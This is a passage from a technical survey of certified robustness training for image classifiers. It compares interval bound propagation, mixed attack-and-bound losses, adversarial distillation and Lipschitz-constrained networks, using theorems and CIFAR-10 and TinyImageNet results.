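At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, the IBP network is about 90 times as tight as the COLT network, but its certified accuracy is 9 points lower. The verifier could prove the looser networks robust by other means, so certification did not require the tightness that IBP training enforced. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy. In a separate experiment with a three-layer network, the effect of high tightness on certified accuracy changed from negative to positive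 between radii of 0.005 and 0.01 (roughly 1.3/255 and 2.6/255), as easier proofs began to outweigh the loss of accuracy.

These training methods differ in more than tightness, so comparing them doesn't prove that tightness alone lowers accuracy. Varying the box size within SABR is a cleaner test. At 2/255, shrinking the box from the full neighbourhood reduced tightness and raised clean and certified accuracy, until its radius was 0.4 times the full radius and tightness fell below 0.5.

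### Existence and impossibility

In ReLU networks, IBP may also restrict which functions the network can fit, and there are theorems for and against this. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, cite a 2020 result that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function while remaining suitable for interval analysis. Later work showed that two hidden layers are enough. Both results establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them or that the network would be of a practical size.

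Mirman and colleagues consider three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, +1 and −1. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust at every radius below 1. They prove that no ReLU network of any size or shape lets IBP certify all three points at all of those radii.

The proof is short for a network f with one hidden layer. Suppose IBP certified all three points at every radius below 1. Then f would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside this interval, so by continuity f(−1) = f(1) = 0.

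1. Take the hidden values at x = −1 and at x = 1, and average them neuron by neuron. The output is an affine function of the hidden values, so it is 0 at this average too.
2. Each hidden neuron computes ReLU(ax + b), which never reverses direction. As r approaches 1, the neuron's interval over [−r, r] grows towards the full range between its values at −1 and 1, and it contains their average before r reaches 1.
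3. There are finitely many neurons, so at some r below 1 every interval contains its average. IBP treats the neurons as independent and allows all the averages at once. Its output interval therefore contains 0, and it cannot certify the middle point at that radius.

Mirman and colleagues extend the result to any depth by induction over the network's operations.

The network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, classifies the points and is robust at every radius below 1. At the middle point, however, IBP's bound allows both ReLUs to equal r at once. The resulting lower bound is 1 − 2r, so IBP certifies only radii below 0.5.

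A second hidden layer can recover almost all of the difference. Let c(z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. The network

f(x) = 2·c(k(1 + x) + ½) + 2·c(k(1 − x) + ½) − 3

is 1 in the middle and −1 on both sides, with steep changes around −1 and 1. Where both steps are flat, IBP computes a constant and is exact. It therefore certifies all three points at radii up to 1 − 1/(2k), which is 0.95 for k = 10 and 0.99 for k = 50. The theorem excludes only a network that works all the way to the limit.

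Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, but this seems too strong for CIFAR-10. The neighbourhoods of images with different labels do not overlap at 8/255 (see the section on robust overfitting), so the existence theorems imply that some network would let IBP certify every training image at that radius. That network might be enormous, and Mirman and colleagues note that converting an arbitrary network into a form suited to intervals is NP-hard.

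A fixed architecture may be able to represent a robust classifier but not one that IBP can certify. Mirman and colleagues place points 2 apart on a line and alternate their labels. A network with one hidden layer can classify any number of these points robustly at every radius below 1. But IBP cannot certify any such network on all the points at radius α once there are 2/α + 5 of them, rounded up. That is 9 points for a radius of 0.5 and 25 for a radius of 0.1.

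### Limits of tighter bounds

Tighter bounds extend the range of functions that networks can express exactly, but they can still be loose. The function max(x, y) can be written with one ReLU as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, its maximum is 1. IBP adds the separate upper bounds of y and the ReLU and gets 2. The triangle relaxation of Wong and Kolter accounts for y appearing in both terms and gets 1.5.

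*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) with exact bounds on every input box under the triangle relaxation, the tightest relaxation that handles each neuron separately. Tighter bounds do help for functions of one input, where IBP can be exact for monotone piecewise-linear functions and the triangle relaxation can also be exact for convex ones.

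Multi-neuron relaxations bound several ReLUs together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even the best such relaxation is inexact for some networks if it considers one layer at a time. In their example, two hidden values u1 and u2 can each reach 2, but only when the other is 0. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair of values that can occur. Because the relaxation is convex and must contain (2, 0) and (0, 2), it also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. Its lower bound is therefore at most 0.

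The error can be arbitrarily large, and for any fixed number of layers considered together, some networks still have an error. But every continuous piecewise-linear function can be represented by a network for which a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation is exact. Such a network can be built by adding suitable ReLUs that don't change the function.

These impossibility results matter less for training than they might seem to, because they concern exact bounds on whole families of boxes. A certificate needs only a positive lower bound on the margin for one image at one radius, so a loose bound is enough if the margin is large.

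### Certified networks under attack

If training on a bound makes a network learn a worse function, the network should also do worse on tests that do not require proofs. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* evaluates certified and adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack. The table shows the robust test errors it reports on CIFAR-10. "Convex" is the bound of Wong and Kolter, which is tighter than IBP, and "fast IBP" is the method of Shi and colleagues.

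| Radius | Adversarial training | Convex | Fast IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 37.8% | 42.7% | 47.6% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 50.6% | 60.9% | 58.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 69.8% | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| ℓ2, 9/255 | 21.7% | 23.3% | 66.1% |
| ℓ2, 18/255 | 24.6% | 31.6% | 76.3% |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 29.8% | 44.7% | 84.9% |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | 38.6% | 63.0% | 90.0% |

The paper puts the CIFAR-10 gap between adversarial training and the best certified method at up to 25 points in clean error and 15 in robust error. Those figures match the results for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the gaps are about 17 and 5 points.

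At 8/255, fast IBP had slightly lower robust error than adversarial training, but its clean error was about 54%, compared with 24% for adversarial training. The near tie in robust error is weak evidence about adversarial training in general, because the experiment used a small residual network. Rice and colleagues' much larger network had far lower robust error, though under a weaker attack. On MNIST, fast IBP had lower robust error than adversarial training at every ℓ∞ radius tested, including 10.4% compared with 32.1% at radius 0.4.

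The convex bound gives better results than fast IBP at every ℓ2 radius and at the smallest ℓ∞ radius in the table, the reverse of the paradox in the previous section. Intervals describe a box well but a ball badly, which likely explains the ℓ2 results. An ℓ2 radius limits the total length of the change, but giving every neuron its own interval loses that shared limit. At a small ℓ∞ radius, tight bounds may be easier to optimize because few ReLUs are undecided.

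### Concentric spheres

The same paper studies the gap under controlled conditions, using two spheres with a common centre in ten dimensions. The network must tell which sphere a point lies on. The paper compares adversarial training with training on the convex bound, and every run uses 500 training points, 10,000 test points and a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons.

The gap widened when the perturbation radius was larger, when the spheres were closer together, and when perturbations were allowed along more directions. Moving the spheres closer produced gaps of up to 30 points in clean error and 35 in robust error. The experiment allowed perturbations only along k random, mutually perpendicular directions, so a larger k made it easier to move a point towards the other sphere without increasing the length of the perturbation. As k grew, the gaps reached 25 points in clean error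 and 45 in robust error.

In that last experiment, the spheres were 20 apart and the perturbations had length 5, so a perfectly robust classifier existed. With the same data and network, training on the bound gave a very different result from adversarial training.

The paper argues that the growing gap is not due to a small sample, because 500 points in ten dimensions is a large one. This is plausible but untested, since the paper does not vary the number of points or report certified error on the training points. It is also not obvious that 500 points is a large sample for a curved boundary that surrounds a ten-dimensional sphere.

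The comparison with adversarial training is stronger evidence than the sample size. Adversarial training did much better with the same 500 points, so the data contained the necessary information, though training on the convex bound might still need more points to extract it. More points would be unlikely to help if its training error were high, whereas a training error near zero would mean that the method had failed to generalize.

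### Unstable neurons

The paper's proposed explanation involves unstable neurons (undecided ReLUs), the only source of looseness in a convex relaxation. When classes are closer together or the radius is larger, the decision boundary needs more linear pieces. More training points then have a ReLU's switching point within their neighbourhoods, which loosens the bound. The enlarged set of possible outputs may then cross the decision boundary even when the true set does not.

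In the experiments, all three changes that widened the gap also increased the number of unstable neurons during training. This is only a correlation, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can change that number while keeping everything else fixed. A harder task, for example, could increase both the number of unstable neurons and the error.

Unstable neurons explain at most part of IBP's underfitting. The networks that Shi and colleagues trained at 8/255 had only 2% to 3% unstable ReLUs, yet misclassified more than half of the unperturbed test images. IBP also loses precision in affine layers, as in the two-input example, while the convex relaxations do not.

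### Wider and deeper networks

If the bound uses up capacity, larger networks should fit better. Width also helps in adversarial training, where Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest networks underfitted. But Rice and colleagues gained only a little robustness by doubling the width of an already large network. Other work has found that extra width improves clean accuracy but makes predictions less stable under perturbation.

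Mao, Müller and colleagues report one of the few direct measurements of fit in certified training. They trained networks with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and plotted IBP-certified accuracy on the training images. As they widened a standard seven-layer network from half to sixteen times its usual width, this accuracy kept rising, though by less each time, and tightness gradually fell. So a wider network could certify some training images that the network of usual width did not.

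Depth had a different effect. Training accuracy rose and tightness fell as they went from three layers to seven, and both trends reversed as they added layers up to thirteen. They attribute this to deeper networks needing stronger regularization to offset the loss of tightness at initialization.

Lack of capacity probably does not explain the decline. Values are at least zero after a ReLU, so adding a layer with identity weights and a ReLU leaves both the values and their intervals unchanged. A thirteen-layer network can therefore copy a seven-layer one and keep all its IBP certificates, provided that the added layers are wide enough. Training the deeper network must have failed to find weights at least as good as those found for the smaller one. A wider network can also copy a narrower one, so the gain from width could come from more capacity, easier optimization or both.

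The effect on certified test accuracy is small. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results that Mao, Müller and colleagues obtained with a complete verifier.

| Training | Radius | Usual width | Double width | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 55.85% | 56.18% | +0.33 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 60.87% | 62.03% | +1.16 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 62.84% | 63.28% | +0.44 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 34.17% | 33.98% | −0.19 |
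| SABR | 8/255 | 34.12% | 34.95% | +0.83 |

They describe the improvement as holding in all settings, but certified accuracy fell slightly for IBP at 8/255, where underfitting is most severe. With 10,000 test images, a change of 0.19 points is 19 images, so neither this fall nor the smallest of the gains is strong evidence. On MNIST, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy by between 0.09 and 0.47 points. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, increasing the width from half to double the usual size raised certified accuracy from 18.76% to 19.92% for IBP and from 20.54% to 21.36% for SABR.

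Mao, Müller and colleagues note that such gains are similar in size to those from several years of progress in training methods. But doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in most layers, and the best result at 8/255 still leaves 65% of test images uncertified. They also cite a proof that IBP training reaches a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough. The results at double width give little sign that practical networks are close to that width.

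## Losses that combine attacks with bounds

If the bound keeps a network from fitting its training images, one remedy is to weaken the bound during training and prove robustness afterwards with a stronger verifier. IBP training produces a network that IBP can verify, but a complete verifier can prove robustness from much looser bounds, so training can put more weight on classifying images correctly. According to Melis and colleagues, all the leading certified training methods now combine attacks with IBP in this way.

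### MTL-IBP and its relatives

MTL-IBP is the simplest combination. (MTL stands for multi-task learning, where the two tasks are robustness under attack and provable robustness.) Training handles each batch in three steps:

1. Attack the images and compute the loss on the perturbed versions, L_attack.
2. Propagate intervals from the full neighbourhood of each image and compute the loss on the worst-case logits, L_bound.
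3. Update the weights to lower α · L_bound + (1 − α) · L_attack.

The coefficient α is between 0 and 1 and stays fixed throughout training. De Palma and colleagues presented this loss with two variants. CC-IBP mixes the logit margins in the same proportions and computes a single loss from the mixture. Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which is equivalent to minimizing L_attack^(1−α) · L_bound^α.

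As an invented example, take an image with an attack loss of 0.8 and a bound loss of 2.0.

| α | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.812 | 0.807 |
| 0.1 | 0.920 | 0.877 |
| 0.5 | 1.400 | 1.265 |

The bound can strongly influence the loss even when α is small. If wide intervals raised the bound loss to 200, MTL-IBP at α = 0.01 would give a loss of 2.79, of which 2.0 would come from the bound. Exp-IBP would give 0.85 at the same α, so it needs a larger α than MTL-IBP for similar results.

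### SABR and TAPS

SABR reduces the region that the bound has to cover, using a fraction τ between 0 and 1:

1. Attack the image to find a harmful perturbation.
2. Move the perturbed image back towards the original until every colour value is within (1 − τ)ε of where it started.
3. Propagate intervals from a box of radius τε around that point and compute the loss on the worst-case logits.

Suppose ε is 8/255, τ is 0.25 and the attack has raised a colour value by 8 brightness levels. Measured from the original value, SABR moves the change back to 6 levels and propagates the interval from 4 to 8. The box always fits inside the full neighbourhood but excludes most of it, so a low SABR loss does not guarantee robustness.

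In the two-input example from the first section, the true minimum of the margin is 0.1, but IBP gives a lower bound of −0.1. SABR gives 0.1 − 0.2τ, so the robust point no longer counts as an error when τ is below 0.5. CC-IBP gives the same formula with α in place of τ. The two methods agree here because the network is linear, and they generally differ once ReLUs switch on or off within the neighbourhood.

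TAPS keeps the full perturbation region and splits the network in two. It propagates intervals through the early layers, then attacks the later layers by searching the resulting box of hidden values for the point with the highest loss. The intervals overestimate the effect of a perturbation and the attack may underestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's smaller box.

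TAPS would not help in the two-input example if the split came after the first layer. The attack could set both hidden values to −0.2, a combination no input can produce, and would find the same false margin of −0.1 as IBP.

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if a single parameter moves it continuously from the attack loss to the bound loss and its value always stays between the two. MTL-IBP, CC-IBP, Exp-IBP and SABR are all expressive. They argue that this flexibility matters more than the exact formula. As evidence, they retuned SABR on TinyImageNet and on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, and it performed about as well as their own three losses and much better than earlier publications had reported.

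### From adversarial training to IBP

Changing α while keeping the network and images fixed shows what the bound contributes. De Palma and colleagues did this for three losses on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Clean accuracy fell steadily as α rose, while certified accuracy under a complete verifier sometimes rose before it fell. The table gives the approximate α values at which they found the best tradeoff between clean and certified accuracy.

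| Loss | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | α near 0.01 | α near 0.5 |
| MTL-IBP | α between 0.001 and 0.01 | α near 0.5 |
| Exp-IBP | α near 0.1 | α near 0.5 |

At α = 0, these losses reduce to adversarial training, and a complete verifier can prove almost nothing about the resulting network. Raising α to about 0.01 is enough for CC-IBP to reach a certified accuracy above 60% at a radius of 2/255. A larger radius leaves more ReLUs undecided and makes branch and bound less effective, so training must do more to make the network verifiable.

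Melis and colleagues found a similar pattern on TinyImageNet with their own mixed loss, described below. As they reduced α from 0.05 to 0.0005, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy rose too at first, then dropped sharply.

All these curves come from images outside the training set, so they do not show where certified training accuracy peaks. It probably also peaks somewhere between α = 0 and α = 1, because at α = 0 the verifier should fail on training images for the same reason that it fails on test images, and at α = 1 underfitting is worst. If certified accuracy peaked at a smaller α on training images than on test images, the extra weight on the bound would be improving generalization. If both peaks were at the same α, the best setting would be the one that let the network fit and certify the most training images.

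At 8/255, the IBP-certified test accuracy of MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP did not keep rising with α, although a larger α puts more weight on the IBP loss. A perfect optimizer would reach the lowest IBP training loss at α = 1. The attack loss may therefore help the optimizer find better weights, though better generalization could also explain the test result.

De Palma and colleagues also checked whether the best training loss is the one closest to the true worst-case loss, which they estimated by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per wrong class on 100 held-out images. For MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and SABR, the α with the best combination of clean loss and estimated worst-case loss was not necessarily the one whose training loss matched the estimate most closely. With the better settings, the training loss was above the estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. A somewhat pessimistic loss may make proofs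 easier at 2/255, while the full bound seems to be too strict at 8/255.

### Overfitting as α approaches zero

With a multi-step attack and α = 0, MTL-IBP is ordinary adversarial training, so robust overfitting should return if the network and training schedule match those in the experiments of Rice and colleagues. It is unknown how much weight on the bound would prevent it. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) study a different but related problem, catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist only a weak single-step attack.

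When a ResNet-18 variant was trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with FGSM alone, its accuracy under multi-step attacks collapsed about halfway through training at a perturbation radius of 8/255 and was zero by the third epoch at 24/255. Adding enough of the bound loss through MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented the collapse at both radii. This may work because narrow intervals make the network closer to linear around each image, which keeps the single-step attack effective.

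A method called ForwAbs also prevented the collapse. It adds a penalty to the attack loss, based on how wide the output intervals would be if every ReLU passed its input through unchanged. The calculation starts with a width of 2ε at every input, multiplies by |W| at each affine layer and adds up the widths at the output. This takes one extra pass through the network, while IBP takes about two.

In the same setting, a strong ℓ1 penalty reduced the IBP loss much less than ForwAbs did. This weakens the earlier argument that ℓ1 penalties help certified training by narrowing the intervals, at least for deep networks. Both the total size of the weights and the way large weights line up across successive layers matter.

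Adding the bound loss does not reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting. On SVHN at 12/255, training with a noisier version of FGSM did not collapse, but some runs collapsed when De Palma, Durand and colleagues added MTL-IBP. They attribute this to the MTL-IBP loss being extremely sensitive in deep networks, where the bound can dominate the loss or hardly affect it.

These results do not show whether the bound prevents robust overfitting, and the runs were much shorter than the 200 epochs that Rice and colleagues used. To find the α at which robust overfitting returns, one would have to train for a long time with a multi-step attack and plot accuracy under attack on both training and test images.

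De Palma, Durand and colleagues ran a 160-epoch experiment with a seven-layer convolutional network that is standard in certified training. The table shows the network's final CIFAR-10 test accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs. Exp-IBP used single-step attacks, and its α was chosen for accuracy under attack rather than certified accuracy.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
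| PGD, 10 steps | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.4% | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| IBP | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% |

At 8/255, IBP training was almost 11 points worse than training against ten-step PGD. At 24/255, it was slightly better, even though both were tested with an attack. The accuracy lost by training on a bound therefore depends on how well adversarial training works at the same radius. Adversarial training might underfit at a radius as large as 24/255 or generalize badly, and final test accuracy does not show which. The advantage did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where IBP reached 3.8% at 24/255 and ten-step PGD reached 6.2%.

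The Exp-IBP network had zero IBP-certified accuracy at 8/255. A small amount of the bound loss can improve accuracy under attack without making the network certifiable by IBP.

### Gains at small and large radii

*CTBENCH* compares these losses with pure IBP. The table gives its results as Melis and colleagues report them, with clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second. The TAPS column gives the result for whichever of TAPS and STAPS had the higher certified accuracy.

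| Images and radius | IBP | SABR | TAPS or STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5% / 56.0% | 77.9% / 63.6% | 77.1% / 64.2% | 78.8% / 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5% / 35.3% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 50.0% / 35.3% | 54.3% / 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8% / 19.8% | 30.6% / 21.0% | 30.6% / 22.3% | 36.0% / 27.7% |

At a radius of 2/255, MTL-IBP improved clean accuracy by 11 points and certified accuracy by 8. At 8/255, it improved clean accuracy by almost 6 points but certified accuracy by only 0.13 points, or 13 of the 10,000 test images. This last difference is too small to separate the methods. When De Palma trained four networks with SABR and four with MTL-IBP at 8/255, the 95% confidence intervals for average certified accuracy were ±0.29 and ±0.47 points.

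De Palma's results for CC-IBP, averaged over six runs, show why the two radii differ. The table sorts the test images by cause, as in the section on certified training accuracy, but uses AutoAttack.

| Test images, CC-IBP | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without perturbation | 20.17% | 45.87% |
| Correct, but AutoAttack succeeds | 10.80% | 18.07% |
| AutoAttack fails, but no proof | 5.52% | 1.17% |
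| Proved robust | 63.51% | 34.89% |

A perfect verifier could certify at most another 1.17% of the images at 8/255. Most of the certified error still comes from images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. Networks trained with the mixed losses make fewer of these errors than those trained with IBP, but the additional correct predictions are rarely certified. Since so few images could be robust but uncertified, most of the newly correct ones are presumably vulnerable to attack.

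Loosening the bound therefore works well against underfitting at 2/255, where a complete verifier can compensate for looser bounds. At 8/255, networks trained this way classify more images correctly but are robust on hardly any more.

### Pareto fronts and undertuning

Comparing single networks can be misleading, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead compared Pareto fronts, the sets of networks for which no known alternative improves one accuracy without lowering the other.

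For each method, the search jointly tuned the learning rate, optimizer, ramp-up length, training radius, ℓ1 penalty, attack settings and method-specific constants such as α and τ. It used a statistical model of earlier results to choose promising settings, and ran three times with 100 trials each. To save time, it compared trials with fast incomplete verifiers and used a complete verifier only on a selection of the best networks.

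The search found better versions of nearly every method. At 2/255, SABR gained more than 1 point in both clean and certified accuracy over the best earlier results. CROWN-IBP gained almost 6 points in clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP improved by about 2 points on both measures.

Only SABR and MTL-IBP contributed to the combined Pareto front at 2/255, so mixed losses kept their advantage even after the older methods were better tuned. SABR generally gave the highest clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, all four methods contributed, including plain IBP from 2018. IBP and CROWN-IBP had the best certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP did best when certified accuracy took priority. The differences were modest throughout, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

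Because of this undertuning, earlier training missed better networks that the architecture could support. This suggests an optimization bottleneck if the gains from tuning come from settings that affect how well training minimizes a given loss, such as the learning rate and the number of warm-up epochs. But the training radius, ℓ1 penalty and final value of α change the loss itself, so a gain from tuning them might mean that the old loss restricted the network too much.

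Kaulen and colleagues found examples of both. They trace MTL-IBP's better tradeoffs at 2/255 to more epochs of ordinary training before certified training begins, which supports the optimization explanation. On TinyImageNet, however, the most important changes were a different training radius and a smaller α. IBP benefited from more weight on the clean loss and longer warm-up and ramp-up phases, so its improvement could have either cause.

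Another comparison more clearly suggests an optimization problem. An earlier method used the MTL-IBP loss with α = 0.5 at 8/255 but trained the network in stages, and reached 26.22% certified accuracy under IBP. De Palma and colleagues reached 34.61% with the same loss and α. They attribute the difference partly to the staged training and partly to their use of the initialization and penalties from Shi and colleagues, though other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

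At 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues often found higher clean accuracy at a similar certified accuracy, but rarely improved on the best certified accuracy. Better tuning of existing methods does not seem to be enough to raise it at this radius. A different training algorithm might help, or ReLU networks of this size may have few better solutions under IBP.

### Adversarial distillation

In distillation, a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network. Melis and colleagues (June 2026) used an adversarially trained teacher to replace the attack loss in MTL-IBP. Their method, AD-CERT, works as follows:

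1. Train a teacher against PGD attacks and freeze its weights.
2. For each training image x, attack the student to find a perturbed version x_adv.
3. Compare the teacher's class probabilities P_T on the original image with the student's probabilities P_S on the perturbed image.
4. Propagate intervals through the student and compute its IBP loss.
5. Update the student to lower

(1 − α) · KL(P_T(x) ‖ P_S(x_adv)) + α · L_bound.

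KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and otherwise positive. The teacher and student have the same architecture, and the IBP loss does not use the teacher.

Melis and colleagues show that the first term gives the same weight updates as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the usual labels. The derivative of the term with respect to the student's logit for class i is P_S(x_adv)_i − P_T(x)_i, which is zero once the student matches the teacher. If the teacher assigns 70% to "cat" and 20% to "dog", the term is minimized when the student's cat logit exceeds its dog logit by log(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. With an ordinary "cat" label, cross-entropy keeps decreasing as the cat logit rises further above the others, so no finite difference minimizes it.

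This could help with overconfident labels, one of the proposed causes of robust overfitting. It could also ease underfitting by no longer rewarding ever larger margins. However, the IBP loss, which has weight α, still uses the ordinary labels and so still rewards larger margins.

The table compares AD-CERT with MTL-IBP and CC-Dist, which De Palma published four months before AD-CERT. CC-Dist adds distillation to CC-IBP by making the student's last hidden layer resemble the teacher's. Melis and colleagues took the MTL-IBP and CC-Dist figures from earlier work. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

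| Images and radius | MTL-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% / 64.41% | 81.55% / 64.60% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% / 35.41% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% / 27.73% | 43.78% / 27.88% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in every row, but its lead over CC-Dist is only 0.3 to 0.5 points, and its clean accuracy is lower. Melis and colleagues also report a 5.40-point lead at 2/255 after retraining both methods with the same teacher and settings. CC-Dist reached only 59.80% in that comparison, but it had averaged 64.43% over De Palma's six runs. The larger lead therefore reflects CC-Dist's performance with that teacher and those settings more than it reflects progress by AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the lead.

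Random variation is another concern at 8/255. AD-CERT has a certified accuracy of 35.84% in the main comparison and 35.60% in the retrained one, a difference almost as large as its lead over CC-Dist. In De Palma's repeated runs, adding distillation to CC-IBP raised average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% at 2/255, with confidence intervals that did not overlap, but only from 34.89% to 35.05% at 8/255, a gain well within the intervals. Clean accuracy improved at both radii.

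Melis and colleagues also trained students at 8/255 without the IBP loss, one of which classified 77.08% of test images correctly when clean and 41.64% under AutoAttack. The AD-CERT student, which learned from a somewhat different teacher, reached 53.69% and 36.69%. The architecture and training images are therefore enough for much better clean accuracy and somewhat better accuracy under attack. Adding the IBP loss makes the student certifiable but lowers its clean accuracy by about 23 points, even with a good teacher to imitate.

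## Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

Lipschitz-constrained networks can be certified without interval bounds. Their architecture limits any change in output to a fixed multiple of the change in input, which is enough to prove robustness. If these networks also fit their training images badly, interval bounds cannot be the only cause of underfitting in certified training.

### The certificate

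A function f has Lipschitz constant 1 if ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ for every input x and every change δ, with all lengths in ℓ2 norm. Suppose f computes the logits and class t has the highest one at x. For any other class k, the perturbation can reduce the gap between the two logits by at most

‖e_t − e_k‖ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ √2 · ‖δ‖,

where e_t − e_k is the vector with 1 in position t, −1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The prediction is therefore safe within radius ε if the gap between the top two logits exceeds √2·ε.

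At ε = 36/255, the smallest radius in common use, the gap has to exceed 0.20, and at 72/255 and 108/255 it has to exceed 0.40 and 0.60. These radii are small. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by 0.65 of a brightness level. One pass through the network gives the gap, so certification needs no verifier or time limit.

The factor √2 applies only when the Lipschitz limit covers all the logits together. If each logit only has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by itself, the gap can shrink by 2‖δ‖, and the required gap at 36/255 rises to 0.28.

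A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so it is at most 1 if each layer's constant is at most 1. But this bound can be loose. Suppose one layer keeps the first of two signals and shrinks the second to a tenth of its size, and the next layer shrinks the first to a tenth and keeps the second. Each layer has a constant of 1, but together they shrink both signals to a tenth. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Networks that use them usually replace the ReLU with an activation that sorts values in pairs, which also preserves length.

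### Decision boundaries under a slope limit

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) explains that a Lipschitz limit need not restrict which classifications a network can fit. Every ordinary network g has some finite Lipschitz constant L, and g/L has a constant of 1 and picks the same class as g for every image. But dividing by L also shrinks the gaps between class scores, which certificates depend on, so this argument applies to clean accuracy and not to certificates.

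For two classes and a single output whose sign gives the class, the signed distance function gives the best certificates. Its value is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its absolute value is exactly the largest radius within which the predicted class cannot change. For example, the signed distance function 1 − |x| certifies the three points on a line at every radius below 1, which IBP cannot do with any network.

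Béthune and colleagues also tested how much a real network can fit. They gave the CIFAR-100 training images random labels and trained a small network with two orthogonal layers of 1,024 neurons and a normalized output layer. One run used cross-entropy with the logits multiplied by 256. The other minimized

−gap + 256 · max(0, m − gap), with m = 36/255,

which heavily penalizes any gap below m and only mildly rewards larger ones. The table gives accuracies on the training images.

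| Loss | Correct | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.9% | 38.2% | 2.1% |
| Gap-based loss | 99.8% | 91% | 19% |

On new images, both networks had chance-level clean accuracy (1%) and no certified accuracy, because random labels contain nothing to generalize from. But the network certified nine in ten of the randomly labeled training images, and true labels should be easier to fit because similar images tend to share them. The slope limit is therefore a poor explanation for underfitting at 36/255. Changing the loss alone moved certified training accuracy by 53 points.

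### Temperature and the points that training gives up

An ordinary network that classifies every training image correctly can push cross-entropy towards zero by scaling up its logits. A 1-Lipschitz network can't do this, because its logit gaps are limited by the distance between images. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, and each image's gap is its correct-class logit minus the logit for the other image's class, the two gaps add up to at most √2·D.

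Take an image with ten possible classes, where the correct logit is 0.2 above nine equal ones. This gap is right at the threshold for a certificate at 36/255, yet the cross-entropy is 2.12, compared with 2.30 for pure guessing. Anyone watching the loss would conclude that the network had learned almost nothing. Multiplying the logits by 20 inside the loss brings it down to 0.15 for the same network. Béthune and colleagues call this multiplier the temperature, τ. (Other papers divide by the temperature, so their low values correspond to high values here.)

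The temperature also changes which function has the lowest loss. In an invented example with six training points on a line, class + has two points at 0 and one at 2, and class − has one point at 1 and two at 3. A function that zigzags between 0.5 and −0.5 has a slope of at most 1 and classifies all six correctly. The table gives the outputs of the 1-Lipschitz function that minimizes the cross-entropy log(1 + e^(−τ·margin)), where the margin is the output for class + and its negative for class −.

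| τ | Output at 0 (+) | At 1 (−) | At 2 (+) | At 3 (−) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 | 4 of 6 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −1.06 | 4 of 6 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 6 of 6 |

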